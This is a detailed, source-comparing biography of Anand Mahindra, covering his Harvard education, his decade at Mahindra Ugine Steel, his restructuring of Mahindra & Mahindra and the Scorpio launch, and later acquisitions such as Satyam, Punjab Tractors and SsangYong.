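# Anand Mahindra: His Career from Harvard to Chairman of the Mahindra Group

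## How did Anand Mahindra get from Harvard to the family's steel company?

Anand Gopal Mahindra (born 1 May 1955) is an Indian industrialist and the chairman of the Mahindra Group, whose companies make vehicles and tractors and also work in information technology, finance, property and hotels. The group has more than 350,000 people across 100 countries, according to the Reserve Bank of India's profile *Shri Anand Gopal Mahindra*. He also chairs two of its listed companies, Mahindra & Mahindra and Tech Mahindra. He has been non-executive chairman of Mahindra & Mahindra since 12 November 2021, according to the company's *Integrated Annual Report 2021-22* (2022). A non-executive chairman leads the board but does not manage the company.

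Mahindra studied film at Harvard and earned an MBA there. He then spent ten years at a steel company his family controlled before moving to Mahindra & Mahindra in 1991.

### The family firm

Mahindra's grandfather and granduncle started the business with a friend in 1945 as a steel trading company called Mahindra & Mohammed. In *Rising together*, an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Mahindra recalled that the company's first advertisement, from November of that year, was about principles and India's industrial development and mentioned no products. The company later became Mahindra & Mahindra (M&M), and his uncle Keshub Mahindra chaired it until 2012.

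In a mid-1990s interview with strategy+business, *An Interview with Keshub Mahindra, Chairman of Mahindra & Mahindra, Bombay, India*, Keshub said the family had once owned all of M&M. By then, the company had more than 100,000 shareholders, and only three members of the family worked there: Keshub, a cousin and a nephew. He was proud of having hired professional managers even when the family owned the whole company, which he thought was unusual among Indian companies.

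M&M is the listed flagship of the Mahindra Group. It makes utility vehicles and tractors and holds stakes in many of the group's other companies. Harvard Business School (2008) counted 98 companies in the group. Journalists often confuse the two. For example, *Full throttle ahead*, a newspaper profile by Kumar Vr (2014), called M&M itself a $16.5 billion multinational group. The difference matters for Mahindra's early career because he began at Mahindra Ugine Steel Company (MUSCO), which had its own listing on the Bombay Stock Exchange, rather than at M&M.

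In Indian business, a promoter is a founder or controlling shareholder, who has special disclosure duties under company law. A family can have great influence over a company without owning most of it. A consultant who had worked closely with Mahindra told Business Today, for *How Anand Mahindra built his $12.5-billion empire*, that in 2000 the family's holdings in group businesses were relatively low, which left him more vulnerable than the Tatas or the Birlas, two larger business houses. A managing director runs a company's operations and is often also its chief executive. Indian accounts use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million).

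### Film at Harvard

Mahindra arrived at Harvard College as an undergraduate in the autumn of 1973. He wanted its liberal-arts education at a time when many Indian families regarded engineering as the highest achievement, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Mahindra Humanities Center is inaugurated at Harvard* (2011).

Harvard gave him a full scholarship, although he came from what Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Humanities 2.0* (2010) described as one of India's wealthiest industrial families. He needed it because of India's currency controls. He told the Hindustan Times, in an interview reposted as *Conflict resolution and creating a better world* (2010), that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would not permit him any foreign exchange, so even a family with plenty of rupees could be unable to pay a bill in dollars. Harvard Magazine reported instead that the Indian government "would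 not pay for his education", which suggests a refused grant, but his own account fits the family's circumstances better.

He majored in Visual and Environmental Studies, the Harvard department that taught film. The subject is now called Art, Film, and Visual Studies, according to the Mahindra Humanities Center's history. For his thesis, he made a film at the 1977 Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. NDTV reported that he mentioned this many years later on Twitter, with a photograph of himself shooting a documentary on a 16mm camera in a village near Indore.

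Accounts of the degree disagree on two points, one of which is the honours Mahindra received. In the McKinsey interview he says he graduated *summa cum laude*, the highest of Harvard's Latin honours. M&M's annual report gives *magna cum laude*, one grade lower, as do two Harvard sources, *Harvard Humanities 2.0* and the Harvard Gazette's *Mahindra gives $10M for Humanities Center* (2010). Harvard awarded the degree and has no reason to understate it, so *magna* is almost certainly right. The McKinsey text is an edited transcript, so the error could be his or an editor's.

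The sources also disagree about a second subject. Business Today says he majored in film-making and photography, while the Free Press Journal says film-making and architecture. Harvard's own accounts mention neither photography nor architecture, and give one concentration, Visual and Environmental Studies, with film as his field within it. The department's name could easily have led one writer to assume photography and another architecture. He may well have taken courses in either, but there is no good reason to call either a second major.

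Mahindra said on Twitter that he studied film because he had wanted to be a filmmaker. He told McKinsey that he had hated hearing he was born with a silver spoon in his mouth, and that this might be why he took the risk of studying something so different. When he graduated he felt released, having succeeded "at something where my father couldn't help me". In Ashoka's *Empathy, Not Bureaucracy, Makes Organizations Great*, he said that his mother, Indira, was a writer who had acted in one film before giving up on Bollywood.

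Anand followed his father in going to America to study, though his choice of subject broke with the family. His father, Harish, was the first graduate from India of the Fletcher School, a school of international affairs in Massachusetts, in 1946. Rachel Kyte, the school's dean, told this story when she gave Anand a medal, in a speech transcribed in *Anand Mahindra's Class Day Keynote at The Fletcher School* (2025). The school's archive still held a recommendation from a Harvard dean and Harish's application, in which he argued that a self-governing India would need people trained in foreign affairs.

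Mahindra told McKinsey that studying film trained him to see patterns, tell stories and empathise with characters, and that leaders do something similar when they work out people's motives and build a narrative for them. In a 2009 television interview he traced his inner confidence to his "adventure in film". He has also called his liberal-arts degree perhaps the most important part of his education, which places it above his MBA. These are large claims, made by a successful man some thirty years or more later. Nobody can check what he would have decided with an engineering degree, though the first business problem he is on record as tackling called for cost accounting.

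### A year around the group

Before his MBA, Mahindra spent a year working at different locations of the group, probably between 1977, when he left Harvard College, and 1979, when he would have started the two-year degree he finished in 1981. Bharat Doshi, later the group's chief financial officer, described that year in Outlook Business' *Anand Mahindra*, an admiring profile built on interviews with senior colleagues. Doshi remembered that Mahindra took the train to M&M's Kandivli plant in Mumbai like everyone else, though he could easily have gone by car. He also remembered that Mahindra asked a great many questions and looked at everything with "fresh and questioning eyes".

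Doshi worked for the group for 40 years and was speaking about his chairman, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. The claim about the year itself is easier to believe. It would mean that Mahindra had seen the group's plants from the inside before business school taught him how to describe their problems.

### Ten years in steel

He received his MBA from Harvard Business School in 1981 and returned to India to join MUSCO. In Kumar Vr's profile, he describes himself as an "accidental entrepreneur" who simply joined the family business. His first post was executive assistant to the finance director. According to Outlook Business, the post was in a section headed by his father, Harish. The Mahindra Group press release *Anand Mahindra receives Business India's prestigious Businessman of the Year Award* (2008) also states that he began his career under Harish.

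MUSCO made alloy and special steels in electric arc furnaces, which melt metal, mostly scrap, with an arc from carbon electrodes. They need no blast furnace or coke ovens, so a fairly small firm can afford them. But in India, licensing kept small firms out of the business. Keshub Mahindra told strategy+business that the government decided who could make a product and how much of it. M&M, for example, could make no more than 10,000 tractors a year, even if there was demand for 50,000. Officials also set prices for a long time. The system restricted companies, but it protected those that already had licences.

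MUSCO lost that protection at about the time Mahindra arrived. Six companies had shared the industry until the government issued about 30 new licences to arc-furnace producers. The pressure on MUSCO probably mounted over several years. Outlook Business describes a sixfold expansion "overnight", but that figure is right only if every licence holder built a plant, and steel plants take time to build.

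At a crisis meeting, Mahindra asked MUSCO's managers whether they had thought of maximising contribution by lowering costs. Their faces and answers showed that few of them fully understood cost curves or knew what he meant by "contribution". Outlook Business takes this scene from a Harvard Business Review article, without giving its title, author or date. Mahindra Group's press release *Anand Mahindra receives Harvard Business School Alumni Achievement Award* (2008) mentions that the same journal called him a Renaissance man, possibly in the same article. The story of the meeting is therefore second-hand, and it reads like an anecdote that has been told many times. It is still believable, because managers who had worked for years with few competitors, and with prices and volumes set by officials, had had little reason to think about such things.

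Contribution is the price of a unit minus its variable cost, which is the cost the company incurs only if it makes that unit. For steel, the variable cost is largely scrap, alloying metals and electricity. Contribution goes first towards fixed costs such as salaried staff and interest, which the company must pay whether or not the furnace runs, and then towards profit.

An invented example shows why the idea matters when competitors arrive. Suppose a steelmaker sells at Rs 10,000 a tonne and has variable costs of Rs 7,000, so each tonne contributes Rs 3,000 towards fixed costs. If fixed costs are Rs 30 lakh a month, the company breaks even at 1,000 tonnes. Now new producers push the price down to Rs 9,000. The contribution falls to Rs 2,000 and the break-even point rises to 1,500 tonnes, just when customers have more suppliers to choose from. If the company can cut its variable costs by Rs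 500 a tonne, the contribution rises to Rs 2,500 and the break-even point falls to 1,200 tonnes.

With the same figures, a manager who looks only at full cost can wrongly reject an order at Rs 9,000 a tonne when the furnace would otherwise stand idle. At 1,000 tonnes a month, the full cost is Rs 10,000 a tonne (Rs 7,000 variable and Rs 3,000 fixed), so the order appears to lose Rs 1,000 a tonne. But the company has to pay the fixed costs anyway, so rejecting the order leaves it Rs 2,000 a tonne worse off.

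After the meeting, Mahindra began a gradual turnaround by cleaning up MUSCO's inventory and streamlining its supply chain, according to Outlook Business. Stocks of scrap and unsold steel tie up money that a company has usually borrowed, and borrowing in India was expensive. Keshub Mahindra put the interest on working capital at 18 to 19 per cent in the mid-1990s. At that rate, holding stock worth Rs 1 crore costs Rs 18 to 19 lakh a year. A company can save a good deal by buying closer to its needs and selling surplus stock, even if it doesn't change how it makes steel.

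It is hard to judge how well this worked. The profile gives no figures for MUSCO's stocks, output or profits, before or after, and the word "turnaround" depends on the magazine's account. Mahindra became MUSCO's president and deputy managing director in 1989, and joined the board of M&M on 23 November that year. His promotion is only weak evidence that he did good work, because his family controlled the company.

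Kumar Vr also credits him with taking the group into property development and hotels while he was at MUSCO. But according to Columbia Business School, Arun Nanda, a group executive since 1973 and later chairman of its holiday-resort company, helped to launch the hospitality business in 1996. Mahindra had left MUSCO five years earlier. Mahindra may have proposed the idea in the 1980s and others may have carried it out, but the resort business that customers know came later and owes much to Nanda.

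### Later ties to Harvard

Mahindra kept up his connection with Harvard, which honoured him twice. On 13 October 2008 Harvard Business School gave him its Alumni Achievement Award, which it calls its highest recognition. The four other recipients that year included Jeffrey Immelt, then head of General Electric, and James Wolfensohn, a former president of the World Bank. The school's account of Mahindra's career starts with his move to M&M in 1991 and omits his years in steel.

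Two years later, on 4 October 2010, Harvard announced that he had donated $10 million to its humanities centre in honour of his mother, who had died the year before. The Harvard Gazette reported that it was the largest gift for the study of the humanities in the university's history. Until then, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the president's office had provided most of the centre's funding. The gift gave it an endowment and a new name, the Mahindra Humanities Center. At the inauguration in April 2011, he described the gift as repayment for the scholarship.

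The Hindustan Times asked Mahindra whether a developing country could afford to fund the liberal arts instead of vocational or job-oriented courses. He replied that India must not neglect them, and that his greatest fear was a rush towards subjects with immediate financial returns. He said he had deliberately directed his Harvard gift to a field that would benefit all students rather than to a specifically Indian cause, and promised that his future personal giving in India would go to liberal-arts study. He told McKinsey that he had also brought the liberal arts into the group's management training by starting a week-long executive programme at Harvard Business School each spring and insisting that half the classes cover subjects such as art, music and Roman history.

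Mahindra received the Harvard Medal on 29 May 2014. The alumni association has awarded it since 1981 for extraordinary service to the university, not for business achievement. Harvard Gazette's *HAA honors three* (2014) credited him with co-founding the business school's alumni association in India, being a founding member of Harvard's South Asia Institute, helping to plan a 2006 conference in New Delhi, raising funds among his classmates and making the $10 million gift. Autocar Professional reported that he was the first Indian to receive the medal.

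## What did he change at Mahindra & Mahindra between 1991 and 2002?

Anand Mahindra moved from MUSCO to M&M in 1991 as deputy managing director. He had been on its board since November 1989. He became managing director in April 1997 and also became vice chairman in January 2001, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's annual report. Keshub Mahindra remained chairman throughout. When Anand arrived, the company's turnover was $177 million.

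Not everyone welcomed him. Keshub had left daily operations to professional managers years before. To outsiders, his nephew's appointment looked like the family trying to strengthen its grip on a "cash cow", as Koovappady recalled in *On the future of family businesses* (1999).

### The 1991 reforms

In July 1991, during a foreign-exchange crisis, a new government under P.V. Narasimha Rao began to dismantle the licensing system that had both restricted and protected M&M. The *Statement on Industrial Policy*, reproduced by The 1991 Project, committed the government to welcoming foreign investment and opening all manufacturing to competition.

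Singh (2004) traces how the rules changed for vehicle makers in *Strategic Approach to Strengthening the International Competitiveness in Knowledge Based Industries*. From July 1991, foreigners could automatically take up to 51 per cent of a company making components or any vehicle other than a car. The government stopped requiring licences for car production in 1993, and by the middle of the decade it was approving car companies with 100 per cent foreign ownership. M&M therefore had a few years' warning before it faced wholly foreign-owned rivals, although Outlook Business writes as if it faced them from the start.

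Even so, its market changed quickly. In 1992-93 only two firms made utility vehicles, and the larger had 84.6 per cent of sales. Five years later there were five firms, and the leader's share was 52.3 per cent. The leader, unnamed in Singh's table, was almost certainly M&M, which had 51.1 per cent of the market in 1997-98 according to Business Today's *Will This Machine Change M&M?* (2002).

Keshub told strategy+business that India had opened up too fast. Hyundai could build a new car plant with no surplus workers and borrow abroad at 6 per cent, while M&M had old factories and paid about three times as much for its working capital.

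Weak demand hurt M&M before competition from Hyundai did. According to *The Indian Automobile Industry* (Sumantran, Ramchand and Andrea, 1993), the Indian economy was expected to grow by no more than 2.5 per cent in 1991-92, and jeep makers were paying 66 per cent excise duty. In a 2011 interview with Business Today, *Anand Mahindra on company's transformation and management*, Mahindra called M&M's productivity at the time "abysmal" and said he had worried whether the company would survive for one year.

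### The dispute at Kandivli

Bharat Doshi, the finance chief, remembered that Mahindra spent his early days as deputy managing director at the plant rather than at head office, working on labour relations and research. In 1991 Mahindra announced that workers would get no bonus for Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, unless they raised their productivity. He and other senior executives then went to the Kandivli factory to negotiate with the unions.

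Workers surrounded his office and kept him there for nearly four hours, a form of protest that Indians call a gherao. Mahindra did not give way, and the workers eventually calmed down and agreed to raise productivity. Business Today describes a crowd "baying for his blood", while Doshi remembered a restless workforce gathering outside as Mahindra calmly kept talking to its leaders. Both accounts come from management's side and omit the size of the bonus and any union member's version of the settlement.

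Doshi also recalled the figures that had alarmed the managers. In 1992-93 M&M made about 35,000 tractors and 38,000 vehicles with 17,000 people, or 4.3 machines per person. Maruti, the country's largest carmaker, made 122,000 vehicles with 4,000 people, or 30.5 per person, about seven times as many. The comparison is unfair to M&M because tractors and jeeps are different products from small cars, M&M made its own engines, and some of the 17,000 may have worked in its other businesses, which then included oil drilling and business machines. But these differences are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

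At the engine factory in Igatpuri, 125 km from Mumbai, the roughly 1,230 workers had decided to make no more than 70 engines a day, a limit that left them time to play cards. Three years later, about half as many workers were making 125 engines a day, and output per worker on the shop floor had risen by about 257 per cent.

That is far more than Doshi's estimate of a 50 to 150 per cent rise in productivity. He was speaking of the company's gains generally, and Igatpuri may have been exceptional. He may also have been counting everyone on the payroll. Indian law did not let M&M lay off surplus workers, so, according to Keshub, the company paid some to stay at home until it could find them other jobs. If Igatpuri's surplus workers were still drawing wages, its output per paid worker rose by 79 per cent, which is within Doshi's range.

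Keshub's account also suggests the workers resisted for much longer than the story of the gherao implies. He described a six-month strike at an unnamed plant, around 1994, after M&M told 1,200 workers that it now needed 600 of them to make twice as many parts. The numbers fit Igatpuri closely, but Business Today reported that the Igatpuri workers gave in at about the same time as those at Kandivli. If Keshub meant Igatpuri, the workers' acceptance of the principle in 1991 did not settle the dispute. The arrangement that ended the strike caused new trouble because people disliked being paid to do nothing, but M&M could employ some of them at other plants it was expanding in the region.

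### Six sectors and a war room

In 1994 M&M began to redesign its working processes under the Hindi slogan *Badlo Purane Raaste*, roughly "change the old ways". It also reorganised its management, which until then had been divided into functional departments. A marketing manager might sell both jeeps and tractors, and nobody below top management was responsible for the profit on either.

The new structure had six sectors: automotive, farm equipment, automotive components, infrastructure, trade and financial services, and telecoms and software. Each sector's president controlled its marketing, finance and research, and was, in Keshub's words, "no longer able to pass the buck". M&M sold its business machines division and even its very profitable oil drilling business to concentrate on fields where it might compete with foreign companies.

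Most of the presidents were long-serving managers. domain-b's *The six SBUs of Mahindra & Mahindra* (1999) lists them five years later. Alan Durante, who ran vehicles, and K. J. Devasia, who ran tractors, had joined in 1962. Doshi and Arun Nanda, who ran finance and infrastructure, had joined in 1973. The reorganisation gave experienced managers more power and made it easier to see how each was performing.

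Mahindra has described his own part in several ways. In 1999 he said that he and Keshub had decided to "kick ourselves up" and set the company's direction instead of managing it. In Business Today's 2014 article *Mahindra & Mahindra is betting on new businesses under Anand Mahindra*, he said, "Overnight I redrew the organisation chart and kicked myself upstairs." In Keshub's account, which is the earliest, the chairman, the managing director and the deputy managing director drew up the plan in secret. Anand, then the most junior of the three, may have been the driving force, but he could not have done it alone.

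Along with this structure, he had a theory that business families should behave like aggressive private equity firms, allocating capital, demanding results and overseeing governance while professional managers run the companies. He told Koovappady's interviewers that control no longer created wealth in India and that too much of it could destroy wealth. The argument suited his family, whose shareholdings were fairly low. It also shaped the wider group, which he prefers to call a federation. Each company has its own balance sheet and pays for growth from its own cash flow.

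After Mahindra became managing director in 1997, he and a small team studied the reports that the businesses sent to head office. Nearly all were financial, and the group was not tracking quality, customer satisfaction or staff, according to domain-b's *The Mahindra & Mahindra war room* (1999). The team borrowed a solution from Dana, an American parts maker, with some elements from General Electric.

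Once a month, each sector president and his closest colleagues spent a whole day in the "war room" with Mahindra and the heads of the corporate departments. Beforehand, analysts at head office compared the sector with its industry and circulated their findings. The main tool was a balanced scorecard, which sets measures such as customer satisfaction beside the financial results. The meeting ended with a plan for the following months. Presidents also brought their most promising staff, so Mahindra could judge people two or three levels below him. Between meetings, he was supposed to leave the sectors alone.

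It is difficult to tell how much the new structure improved results. Bhandari wrote in *Shifting gears* (2011) that performance did not improve after the 1994 restructuring and that the share price kept falling. But Koovappady called the share a darling of long-term investors in 1999, and Outlook Business reports that it reached a high of Rs 676 in 2000. The share price collapsed afterwards, while M&M was midway through the most expensive project in its history.

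### Ford and the Escort

That project might never have started. According to Outlook Business, the consulting firm McKinsey advised M&M in the early 1990s to give up vehicles and concentrate on tractors, because it stood no chance against the coming competition. Mahindra has told the story himself without naming the firm. The 2014 Business Today profile places the advice in the late 1990s, but in a post reported in Rediff's *Anand Mahindra's Response to Criticism Wins Hearts* (2024), he linked it to the period just after he joined, which fits better with what M&M did next.

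The board thought the advice deserved consideration and told Mahindra to ask the automotive team, which firmly rejected it. He agreed with the team. Managers will rarely vote to close their own division, so their answer was weak evidence for keeping it, and the team still had no modern vehicle to offer.

M&M turned to Ford for help. Accounts date the partnership to 1993, 1995 or 1996, perhaps because they refer to different stages. Mahindra wanted a joint venture in research and development and told his American counterpart that India was "a sweatshop for brains". Ford preferred manufacturing, and the two companies set up a 50-50 venture to build the Escort, a saloon car, at Nashik. When Ford asked to manage the plant, Keshub said, M&M agreed within a minute because it did not know how to build passenger cars and hoped to learn by watching.

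The Escort sold badly. Autocar Professional's *Why Ford failed in India* explains that it had an old 1.3-litre petrol engine and that the petrol version had no power steering. The market was also weaker than carmakers had predicted. WardsAuto reported in 1998 that they had cut their forecast for annual sales growth from 15–20 per cent to 5–6 per cent, and that Ford was discounting the car.

By then M&M was pulling back. In May 1998 Mahindra said M&M had capped its spending on the venture because it needed the money for a vehicle of its own, and that its stake would fall to about 20 per cent, according to Krishnamoorthy's *Ford Keen To Vend M & M Scorpio Worldwide*. The 2002 Business Today article says, less flatteringly, that Ford had moved on to a Rs 1,700-crore plant near Chennai and M&M could not keep up with investment on that scale. Both explanations are probably true. Ford later bought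 the last 15.88 per cent, according to Just Auto's *Ford takes full control of local subsidiary*.

Mahindra has since said that Ford did M&M "a huge favour" by refusing joint research, because M&M would otherwise have stayed dependent on Ford for technology, though he said this with hindsight, after the new vehicle had succeeded. M&M clearly gained practical experience from working with Ford. The 300 people who had assembled the Escort were the first to assemble the new vehicle, and Ford's engineers helped to test it.

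### The decision to build the Scorpio

Mahindra hired Pawan Goenka from General Motors in 1993 to work on research and development. In *Always look for the silver lining during an adversity*, Goenka recalls seeing a small shed at Nashik and asking where the rest of the research centre was, but the shed was all of it. Four years later, when M&M asked for a plan for its vehicles, he and his colleagues offered either to modify an existing model or to design a completely new one, and Mahindra wanted the new one.

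The project would cost about Rs 600 crore, or about 2.4 years' profit for M&M, which earned about Rs 250 crore a year on revenue of around Rs 4,000 crore. In 1997 Mahindra told the board that without the project they would "die a natural death", and that if they tried it and failed they would "die a sudden death". He preferred to take the risk, and the board backed him.

The same decision seems much safer in his interview with McKinsey. He said he had a hedge because he had already sounded out several big business families about a possible sale, though people assumed he was staking the whole firm on the Scorpio. He said he took risks but would "never bet the company".

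These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless he thought of a forced sale as a kind of death. He does not say what he would have sold (the project, the vehicle business or M&M itself), whether anyone had agreed a price, or whether the board knew. Without an agreed price, the sale option was a weak hedge, because a buyer could have insisted on a low price after a failed launch. Neither Goenka nor Nanda mentions these talks in describing the project. Nanda remembered that the board knew it was risking money and, even more, the company's reputation.

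"Sudden death" was probably an exaggeration. Rs 600 crore over five years is Rs 120 crore a year, a little under half of M&M's profit in 1997. If M&M had kept earning at that rate, it could probably have survived the loss.

Tractors had usually done well when vehicles did badly, and vice versa, but in 2001 both slumped. M&M's vehicle sales had fallen from 68,650 in 1997-98 to 55,920 by the time of the launch, and its market share from 51.1 to 47.5 per cent. If those figures cover the same vehicles, the market had shrunk by about an eighth, which accounts for two-thirds of the lost sales. Tata's Sumo and Toyota's Qualis had taken the rest. M&M's share price fell to Rs 51 in 2001, 92 per cent below its high the year before, and the company dropped out of the Sensex, the Bombay Stock Exchange's index of 30 leading companies.

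Mahindra gathered about 50 of his top managers to discuss what to do. They decided that any company in the group that missed its financial targets would have to close. The meeting became an annual event called Blue Chip, after the status M&M had just lost.

### How M&M built it cheaply

Nanda said the Scorpio was the only project in which Mahindra was hands-on. Goenka led the work under Durante, with 120 engineers whose average age was 27. They split into 19 teams, each with people from design, manufacturing and purchasing. Each team had a cost target, which it divided among individual components. A team that wanted a more expensive seat fabric had to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

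M&M also changed how it dealt with suppliers. It had once told them exactly what to make, down to the number and size of the air vents. For the Scorpio it asked for a system that would cool the vehicle from 40 to 27 degrees in 13 minutes and left the design to them. Sangameshwaran reports in *Scorpio's Low-Cost Drive* that such measures cut the cost of the vehicle by 10 per cent.

Some of the savings carried risks. M&M bought its body-welding line from Wooshin, a Korean firm that had never built a complete one, because established suppliers wanted twice the price. If Wooshin had failed to deliver, the project would have had to start over.

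Most reports from the time of the launch put the total cost at Rs 600 crore, but Sangameshwaran's article and the 2011 Business Today profile give Rs 550 crore. Sangameshwaran converted $120 million at about Rs 46 to the dollar. At Rs 50, the same sum would be Rs 600 crore, so exchange rates may explain the whole difference. He estimated that a global carmaker would have spent about $600 million, five times as much, while the Business Today profile says ten times.

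Either way, M&M's figure leaves out some of the costs. The American firm Lear paid M&M up front for the right to supply all its seats and covered the engineering and tooling costs. M&M also took five years, about twice as long as international manufacturers needed.

### The launch

The Scorpio came out of the Nashik factory on 20 June 2002. The basic diesel cost Rs 5.5 lakh, against Rs 7.35 lakh for the Tata Safari, its closest rival. M&M sold 12,000 in the financial year to March 2003, or about 1,300 a month over roughly nine months. That was slightly more than the 1,000 to 1,200 a month that some analysts thought it needed to break even. By March the company was claiming more than 2,000 a month, and the factory was running at full capacity on a single shift.

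The Scorpio gave M&M a vehicle that city buyers wanted, and later models used the same platform. But according to Goenka, the Bolero, a restyled Armada that M&M had launched two years earlier, sold more and made more money. When Mahindra asked what the restyling would cost, Goenka guessed Rs 20 crore, which turned out to be about right, and Mahindra approved it immediately. Mahindra had decided against modifying an old vehicle for the Scorpio, so the Bolero's success means that the slow decline he warned the board about in 1997 was less certain than he made it sound.

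## How did the group grow under him, and which of its bets paid off?

After the Scorpio, Mahindra greatly enlarged the group, mainly by buying companies and forming joint ventures. A few successes account for much of the return, and M&M later closed or sold many of the rest.

### How big the group became

In 1991 the whole group had revenue of about Rs 1,520 crore, which Business Today estimated from a database of group companies. By 2010/11 it had sales of nearly Rs 37,000 crore and a net profit of more than Rs 4,800 crore. Sales grew about 17 per cent a year over that period, before adjusting for inflation. The 2010/11 sales figure may be too low, because the same article's headline put the group at $12.5 billion, or about Rs 56,000 crore at the time. The lower figure probably leaves out some companies.

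In the year to March 2026, M&M alone had revenue of Rs 145,576 crore and a profit of Rs 15,639 crore, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). With its subsidiaries, it had revenue of Rs 197,793 crore and a profit of Rs 18,622 crore. These larger figures include only a share of the profit of Tech Mahindra, the group's information technology company, and none of its revenue, because M&M owns too little of it. With Tech Mahindra, the group's revenue is about $30 billion.

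Shareholders have done well, though not steadily. Business Today calculated in 2011 that M&M's share price had risen by 995 per cent since Mahindra took charge, which seems to mean since 1991, while the Sensex had risen by 794 per cent. That is a lead of only about one percentage point a year over 20 years. The magazine noted that the shares had split twice since 2005. A split lowers the price of each share without making its owner poorer, so if the magazine did not adjust for the splits, the real gain was much larger.

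M&M's share price rose by 389 per cent in the ten years to 11 August 2026, while the Sensex rose by 181 per cent, according to MarketsMojo, a stock-analysis service. Nearly all of M&M's gain came in the second five years, when its shares rose by 347 per cent and the index by 43 per cent. So between August 2016 and August 2021 the shares gained only about 10 per cent, while the index nearly doubled. Mahindra was executive chairman for most of those first five years.

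### Tech Mahindra and the Satyam auction

In 1986, while Mahindra was still at MUSCO, M&M and British Telecom set up a venture that wrote software for telephone companies. The venture took the name Tech Mahindra in 2006. British Telecom cut its stake to about 30 per cent in 2010 and later sold the rest.

Satyam Computer Services was much larger and served many more industries. In January 2009 its founder and chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that he had inflated its cash balances for years. More than Rs 5,000 crore of the cash it reported did not exist. The government replaced the board, and the new directors looked for a buyer.

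Mahindra had already offered to merge the two companies, but Raju, who sat with him on the board of the Indian School of Business, never replied. Business Today dates the offer to a few weeks before the scandal, while Outlook Business puts it much earlier. Either way, Mahindra was lucky, because he would have been negotiating on the basis of false accounts.

When Satyam came up for sale, Mahindra asked Vineet Nayyar, who ran Tech Mahindra, whether he was confident of pulling it off. Nayyar said yes, and Mahindra told him to buy it. According to Outlook Business, the board was harder to convince, and Mahindra had to explain how they would limit the risks and win back customers.

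Tech Mahindra bid Rs 58 a share for Satyam in the April auction. Larsen & Toubro, an Indian engineering company, bid Rs 45.90 and a fund run by the American investor Wilbur Ross bid Rs 20, Ticker reported. A rival bid of at least 90 per cent of the top one would have forced a second round, according to Information Age, so Tech Mahindra could have won outright with just over Rs 51. It planned to borrow $440 million, about three-quarters of the expected cost. It bought the shares through a subsidiary, Venturbay, to limit its losses to what it had invested if the lawsuits against Satyam went badly, according to FinanceAsia's *Tech Mahindra bags Satyam*.

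Business Today later estimated that Tech Mahindra had paid Rs 2,650 crore for 51 per cent of Satyam, but the filings give a different figure. Satyam first issued 302,764,327 new shares to Venturbay at Rs 58 each, according to a filing with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates listed companies. That comes to Rs 1,756 crore for 31 per cent of the company.

Venturbay then had to offer other shareholders up to Rs 1,154.66 crore for another 20 per cent of Satyam, about 199 million shares (Business Standard, 2009). Hardly anyone sold, because the shares were trading at more than Rs 70. The auction terms allowed Venturbay to buy additional new shares from Satyam instead, which it did. Tech Mahindra's annual report for 2009-10 gives Venturbay's final stake as 42.7 per cent.

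To reach 42.7 per cent, Venturbay must have bought about 199 million new shares. At Rs 58 each, they would have brought the total price to about Rs 2,910 crore, so Tech Mahindra probably paid more than Business Today's estimate and got a smaller stake. If it had bought those 199 million from existing shareholders, its 502 million shares would have been 51 per cent of Satyam's 977 million, but issuing new ones raised the total to 1,176 million. The money did, however, go to Satyam, which badly needed it, rather than to departing shareholders.

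Satyam made a profit of Rs 225 crore in the April–June quarter of 2011 and merged with Tech Mahindra in June 2013. Tech Mahindra's revenue rose from Rs 5,490 crore in 2011-12 (*Annual Report 2011-12*, 2012) to Rs 22,621 crore in 2014-15 (*Annual Report 2014-2015*, 2015). Much of that increase came from adding Satyam's revenue, but the business kept growing afterwards.

Tech Mahindra now has annual revenue of more than Rs 50,000 crore. It builds and runs computer systems for other companies, and telecommunications is still its largest field. In 2024 it released Project Indus, a language model for Hindi and its dialects, which is small compared with those of the leading AI laboratories. Mahindra chairs the board but does not manage the company. Tech Mahindra earned Rs 1,122 crore in the last quarter of 2025, of which M&M's share was Rs 315 crore, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's analyst presentation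 *Bold by Design* (2026). Satyam was one of the group's best purchases, though it was Nayyar and his successors who repaired it.

### Kotak Mahindra

Mahindra made another very successful investment outside the group. In the mid-1980s, while at MUSCO, he backed a small finance company started by Uday Kotak, a young Mumbai financier. The company took the name Kotak Mahindra and, in 2003, became a bank. Mahindra was a co-promoter, but Kotak built and ran the business. The bank is not part of the Mahindra Group, so the group's figures do not include its growth.

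Accounts differ on whether Mahindra ceased to be a promoter of Kotak Mahindra Bank in 2009 or 2013, and neither date is certain. The bank's shareholding filings with the stock exchanges would be the best evidence, because they list promoters by name. Kotak and the Mahindra Group continued to work together in any case. Kotak Mahindra Capital managed the 2009 offer to Satyam's shareholders, and Kotak's private equity arm joined the group in buying GippsAero, an Australian maker of small aircraft.

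### The other large bets

The prices below are Business Today's, from 2011. They exclude money that M&M put in later.

| Bet | M&M's stake | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault cars (2005) | 51% | Joint venture | The Logan sold badly; M&M bought Renault out in 2010 |
| Navistar trucks (2005) | 51% | Joint venture | M&M bought Navistar out and still makes trucks, with a small market share |
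| Punjab Tractors (2007) | 64.6% | About Rs 1,400 crore | Clear success; M&M absorbed the company and kept its Swaraj brand |
| Kinetic two-wheelers (2008) | 80% | Rs 110 crore | M&M withdrew from mass-market scooters and motorcycles |
| Reva electric cars (2010) | 55.2% | Rs 150 crore | The cars sold poorly, but Reva's engineers helped M&M into electric three-wheelers |
| SsangYong, South Korea (2010) | 70% | About Rs 2,100 crore | Insolvent in 2020; KG Group bought it in 2022 |

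Punjab Tractors was in a business M&M already understood. It earned Rs 200 crore in 2008/09, and M&M's 64.6 per cent share of that was a return of about 9 per cent on the purchase price within two years. Business Today's figures give M&M 42 per cent of the tractor market in 2011, including 12 percentage points from Swaraj tractors, and so do not support the magazine's claim that the deal doubled M&M's share. M&M reports that its share had edged up to 43.6 per cent by 2025-26. Over the same 15 years its annual sales rose from about 202,000 tractors to 526,403, so it has mostly grown with the market.

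In two-wheelers, M&M had 7.6 per cent of the scooter market in 2010/11, but its motorcycles failed even though two film stars advertised them. Mahindra admitted on television that he had entered the market with the wrong product.

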